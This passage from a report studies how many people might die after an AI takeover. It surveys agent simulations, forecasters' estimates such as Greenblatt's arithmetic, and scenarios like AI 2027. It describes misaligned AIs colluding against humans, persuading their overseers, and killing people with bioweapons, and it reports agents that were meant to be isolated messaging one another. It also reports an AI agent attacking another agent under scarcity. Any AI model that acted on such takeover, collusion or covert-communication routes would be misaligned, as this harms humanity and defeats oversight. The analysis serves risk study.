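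- Heat from every agent's industry adds up, and people die once the total passes a limit.
- People can't act, and their survival adds nothing to any agent's score.
- The instructions explain what the heat does to people without forbidding it.
- Different models play against one another, both with and without the ability to talk and make binding agreements.

Researchers could then vary how much of its industry an agent would lose by sparing people, from none to a tenth, and run each version with and without a rival. Rivalry would be the problem if agents spared people only when they had no rival, but the problem would be their motives if they let people die even without a rival and with nothing to gain. Researchers could also repeat the runs with no people on the planet. If agents protected the empty planet just as often, their restraint would not show concern for people.

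### Playing a part

Even that experiment would not show whether the agents were pursuing a goal or acting out a familiar story. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83% of trials in which energy was running out, but in only 17% when the instructions called the situation a game. Five other models never attacked in either version. The percentages suggest only six trials per model in each version, but wording also had a large effect in Rehm's much larger set of votes, where changing one sentence raised agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

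An accidental test in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) suggests the same thing. The instructions described a shared resource that needed protecting, but the program always gave agents everything they asked for, and no agent's use affected another. Copies of Claude still took very little, and the most restrained went bankrupt. They acted on the description in their instructions rather than on how the program actually worked. This evidence is only suggestive, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about overfishing and the tragedy of the commons, so their restraint may simply reflect how such stories are meant to end.

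Nothing real is at stake for the agents in these simulations, and no experiment shows that their behaviour would carry over to a superintelligence. Companies train current models to avoid harming people, whereas this report is about AIs that give people little or no weight. Good behaviour in a simulation may result from that training, which would have failed in a misaligned AI. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative because it happened despite the training, though role-play could also explain it.

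Evidence from outside simulations is scarce. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident shows unplanned coordination among one developer's agents, not cooperation between rivals.

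## Scenarios and probability estimates

A few people have estimated how many humans would die after an AI takeover. More have estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, which also depends on how likely a takeover is. Two people can therefore give the same estimate while disagreeing about how likely AIs are to spare anyone. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely and certain to kill everyone puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and so does someone who thinks a takeover is 40% likely and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone.

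### If AIs take over

Christiano thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability closer to 50% than 99%. He thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. An AI might also have plans that leave no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks both are more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all killing them only for resources.

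In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes their institute's warning that misaligned superintelligence would "wipe out humanity, either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Soares doesn't rule out a small future for people in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, but he assigns a low probability to a scenario in which AIs confine humanity to the Solar System and otherwise let it live.

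| Forecaster | Outcome, given a takeover | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of people die | about 50% |
| Greenblatt | Everyone dies | about 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | about 50% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | about 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | close to certain |

### How Greenblatt gets his figures

Greenblatt starts with deaths from industrial expansion:

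1. He gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they care or because somebody else would reward them.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient, make a mistake or can't coordinate in a race. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about 70%.
3. He gives a 30% chance that AIs care much more, enough to use over a thousandth of their resources on people. This lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly.
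4. He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people in about 25% of takeovers, including 15% in which it killed everyone.

He adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. If these three risks are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22%

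which he rounds up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to about 50%.

Greenblatt later revised his estimates upward in the comments, to about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance of something like extinction. The 25% seems to refer to industrial expansion alone, in which case it replaces his earlier 15% and raises the total risk of extinction to about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

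His estimates of the chance that AIs would be kind enough to want people alive also varied, from roughly 50% in one comment to 35% in another. He thought outside payment would be enough about 75% of the time, provided the AIs cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. If the two motives are independent, 35% and 75% combine to 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But the 75% depends on two conditions that may not hold, so the combined figure should be lower.

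Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that some people survive, but they could survive without Earth staying habitable. He suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then pause for probably less than a month to move people into them. Preserving Earth by growing more in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. A faction in a race might not accept a delay that long, so the chance that rival AIs leave Earth habitable is probably well below 75%.

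### Levin's objection

Levin expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His main reason is that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back desperately. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough about people to disempower them rather than kill them, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

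He also argues that societies limit damage until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. Similarly, most air accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

An AI might also act against its own interests. Levin points out that current models often defy people when they slip into a delusional or malicious persona, so a superintelligence might not decide whether to spare humanity by calculating how many galaxies it would lose.

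The argument from resistance is much weaker once AIs hold effectively all power. A faction that wanted some people alive could protect them in shelters while others died. Industrial growth could kill people region by region over several years, so air crashes are also a poor comparison for it.

Without assuming a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He also estimates 89% expected deaths given a takeover, apparently by counting only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the calculation is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. This leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, which are the cases optimists have in mind.

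### Estimates that don't assume a takeover

The best-known figures are for the overall risk from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several:

- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%.
- Elon Musk has put it at around 20%.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%.
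- Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some people who give such estimates mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Someone who counts loss of control could give a high estimate while expecting AIs to take over, leave Earth alone and harm nobody.

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that AI researchers in the large survey mentioned earlier typically put the chance of extinction at 5%. People closer to AI safety give higher figures. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, 59 respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

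### Three stories about what happens to Earth

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the race ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own side to build weapons and robot factories. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits their goals.

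By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that people are too much of an impediment, kills them with biological weapons and stores scans of their brains. By 2035 laboratories and data centres cover Earth, and satellites made from trillions of tons of planetary material orbit the Sun.

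In the story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, the AIs' rivalry ends before the extermination, so nobody dies because an AI feared falling behind another. People die because the AI doesn't want them there. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree with the hopeful side that the AI could do without Earth. They write in a footnote that it could preserve Earth, if Earth were special to it, and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

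Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives enormous new powers to only one side. He argues that a biological attack would be far from certain to kill everyone if people had similar technology for their defence. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would win so easily, but it doesn't show what they would do with Earth if they won.

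In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described a slower scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, companies let software manage their staff because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and aim to produce as much as possible. They sell people cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people realise the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy what people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

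In Critch's retelling of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and banks adapt instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same, and he concludes that competition would drive the process no matter who carried out each step. One reader replied that a company with well-aligned AI could automate just as fully and produce just as much without harming its shareholders. This is a serious objection to the claim that competition alone would kill people, but it matters less if the AIs are already misaligned.

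Humanity could plausibly lose farmland and water early in an industrial expansion. Running out of oxygen is much less plausible, because burning every living thing on Earth would use only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five kinds: unintentional deaths, and deaths intended by states, institutions, individuals or AIs themselves. It gives a story of how each kind could happen, but no probabilities.

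In the story of unintentional deaths, robots gain legal rights, then take over nearly all jobs and become the main consumers and a majority of voters. Landowners find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends.

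Solar panels could displace enough crops to starve people well before Earth became too hot. After about five doublings of today's energy use, panels on the ground would need roughly as much land as the world's crops do now.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Critch's automated companies | Unintentional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a race? | Yes, but the AIs merge before they kill people | Yes, between companies throughout | Yes, for land and jobs |
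| Does anyone with power care? | Not enough to keep people alive | Apparently not once companies no longer need people | Too few to save them |
| Is Earth used before space? | Yes | Yes, and space plays no part | Yes, and space plays no part |

In all three scenarios, industry fills Earth first, as the growth estimates suggest. But none includes a war between superintelligences, which Christiano considers the most dangerous case.

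In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AIs that intend to kill, two AIs take power together and keep the surviving humans entertained until robots can run the economy. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including people, for building materials and fuel. Fuel is a weak reason to do this, since the biosphere would not power a large industry for long.

### Disagreements about facts and about motives

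Some of the disputes are factual, such as how many people would die during a takeover. Greenblatt expects fewer deaths partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Commenters replied that coup leaders want people to rule and may face sanctions if they kill too many, while AIs would have neither reason to hold back. This seems a strong objection, though Greenblatt also points out that killing people early could provoke a stronger response.

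Another commenter thought that starting a nuclear war might be the fastest way for an AI to take over, especially if it feared that a rival would strike first. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that his information on nuclear winter was out of date. But Greenblatt agrees that rivalry makes mass deaths more likely, because among many rogue AIs at least one might gain from releasing a pandemic.

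Christiano and Soares also disagree about how quickly one AI could defeat the others. But most of the gap between Greenblatt's 25% and near-certain extinction comes from disagreement about the AIs' motives. Christiano can imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that AIs care about people at all to 50%, but not to 10%. One of Greenblatt's commenters considered about 25% the highest reasonable estimate of the chance that AIs would spare people out of kindness, and personally put it much lower.

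Greenblatt's estimate changes substantially with either input. If the chance of a small motive were 25% instead of 85%, and such motives still failed 15% of the time, industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people in nearly 80% of takeovers. If the chance of a motive stayed at 85% but a race made it fail half the time, the figure would be nearly 60%. Greenblatt doesn't say how often he thinks a race would have that effect.

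### How much weight the numbers can bear

Only a handful of people have published estimates that assume a takeover, and they read and answer one another. Greenblatt links to earlier discussions for the arguments about motives instead of making them again. When two of these forecasters agree, the reason may be a shared assumption.

Larger surveys don't solve this problem, because they ask about the overall risk. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the large survey's organisers warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said that its respondents were heavily selected for similar beliefs. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess.

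No AI has ever taken over, so forecasts of what would happen next can't be checked against past cases, as election forecasts can. None of the forecasters in this section has published a separate estimate for a takeover by several competing superintelligences, or for the chance that Earth itself stays habitable.
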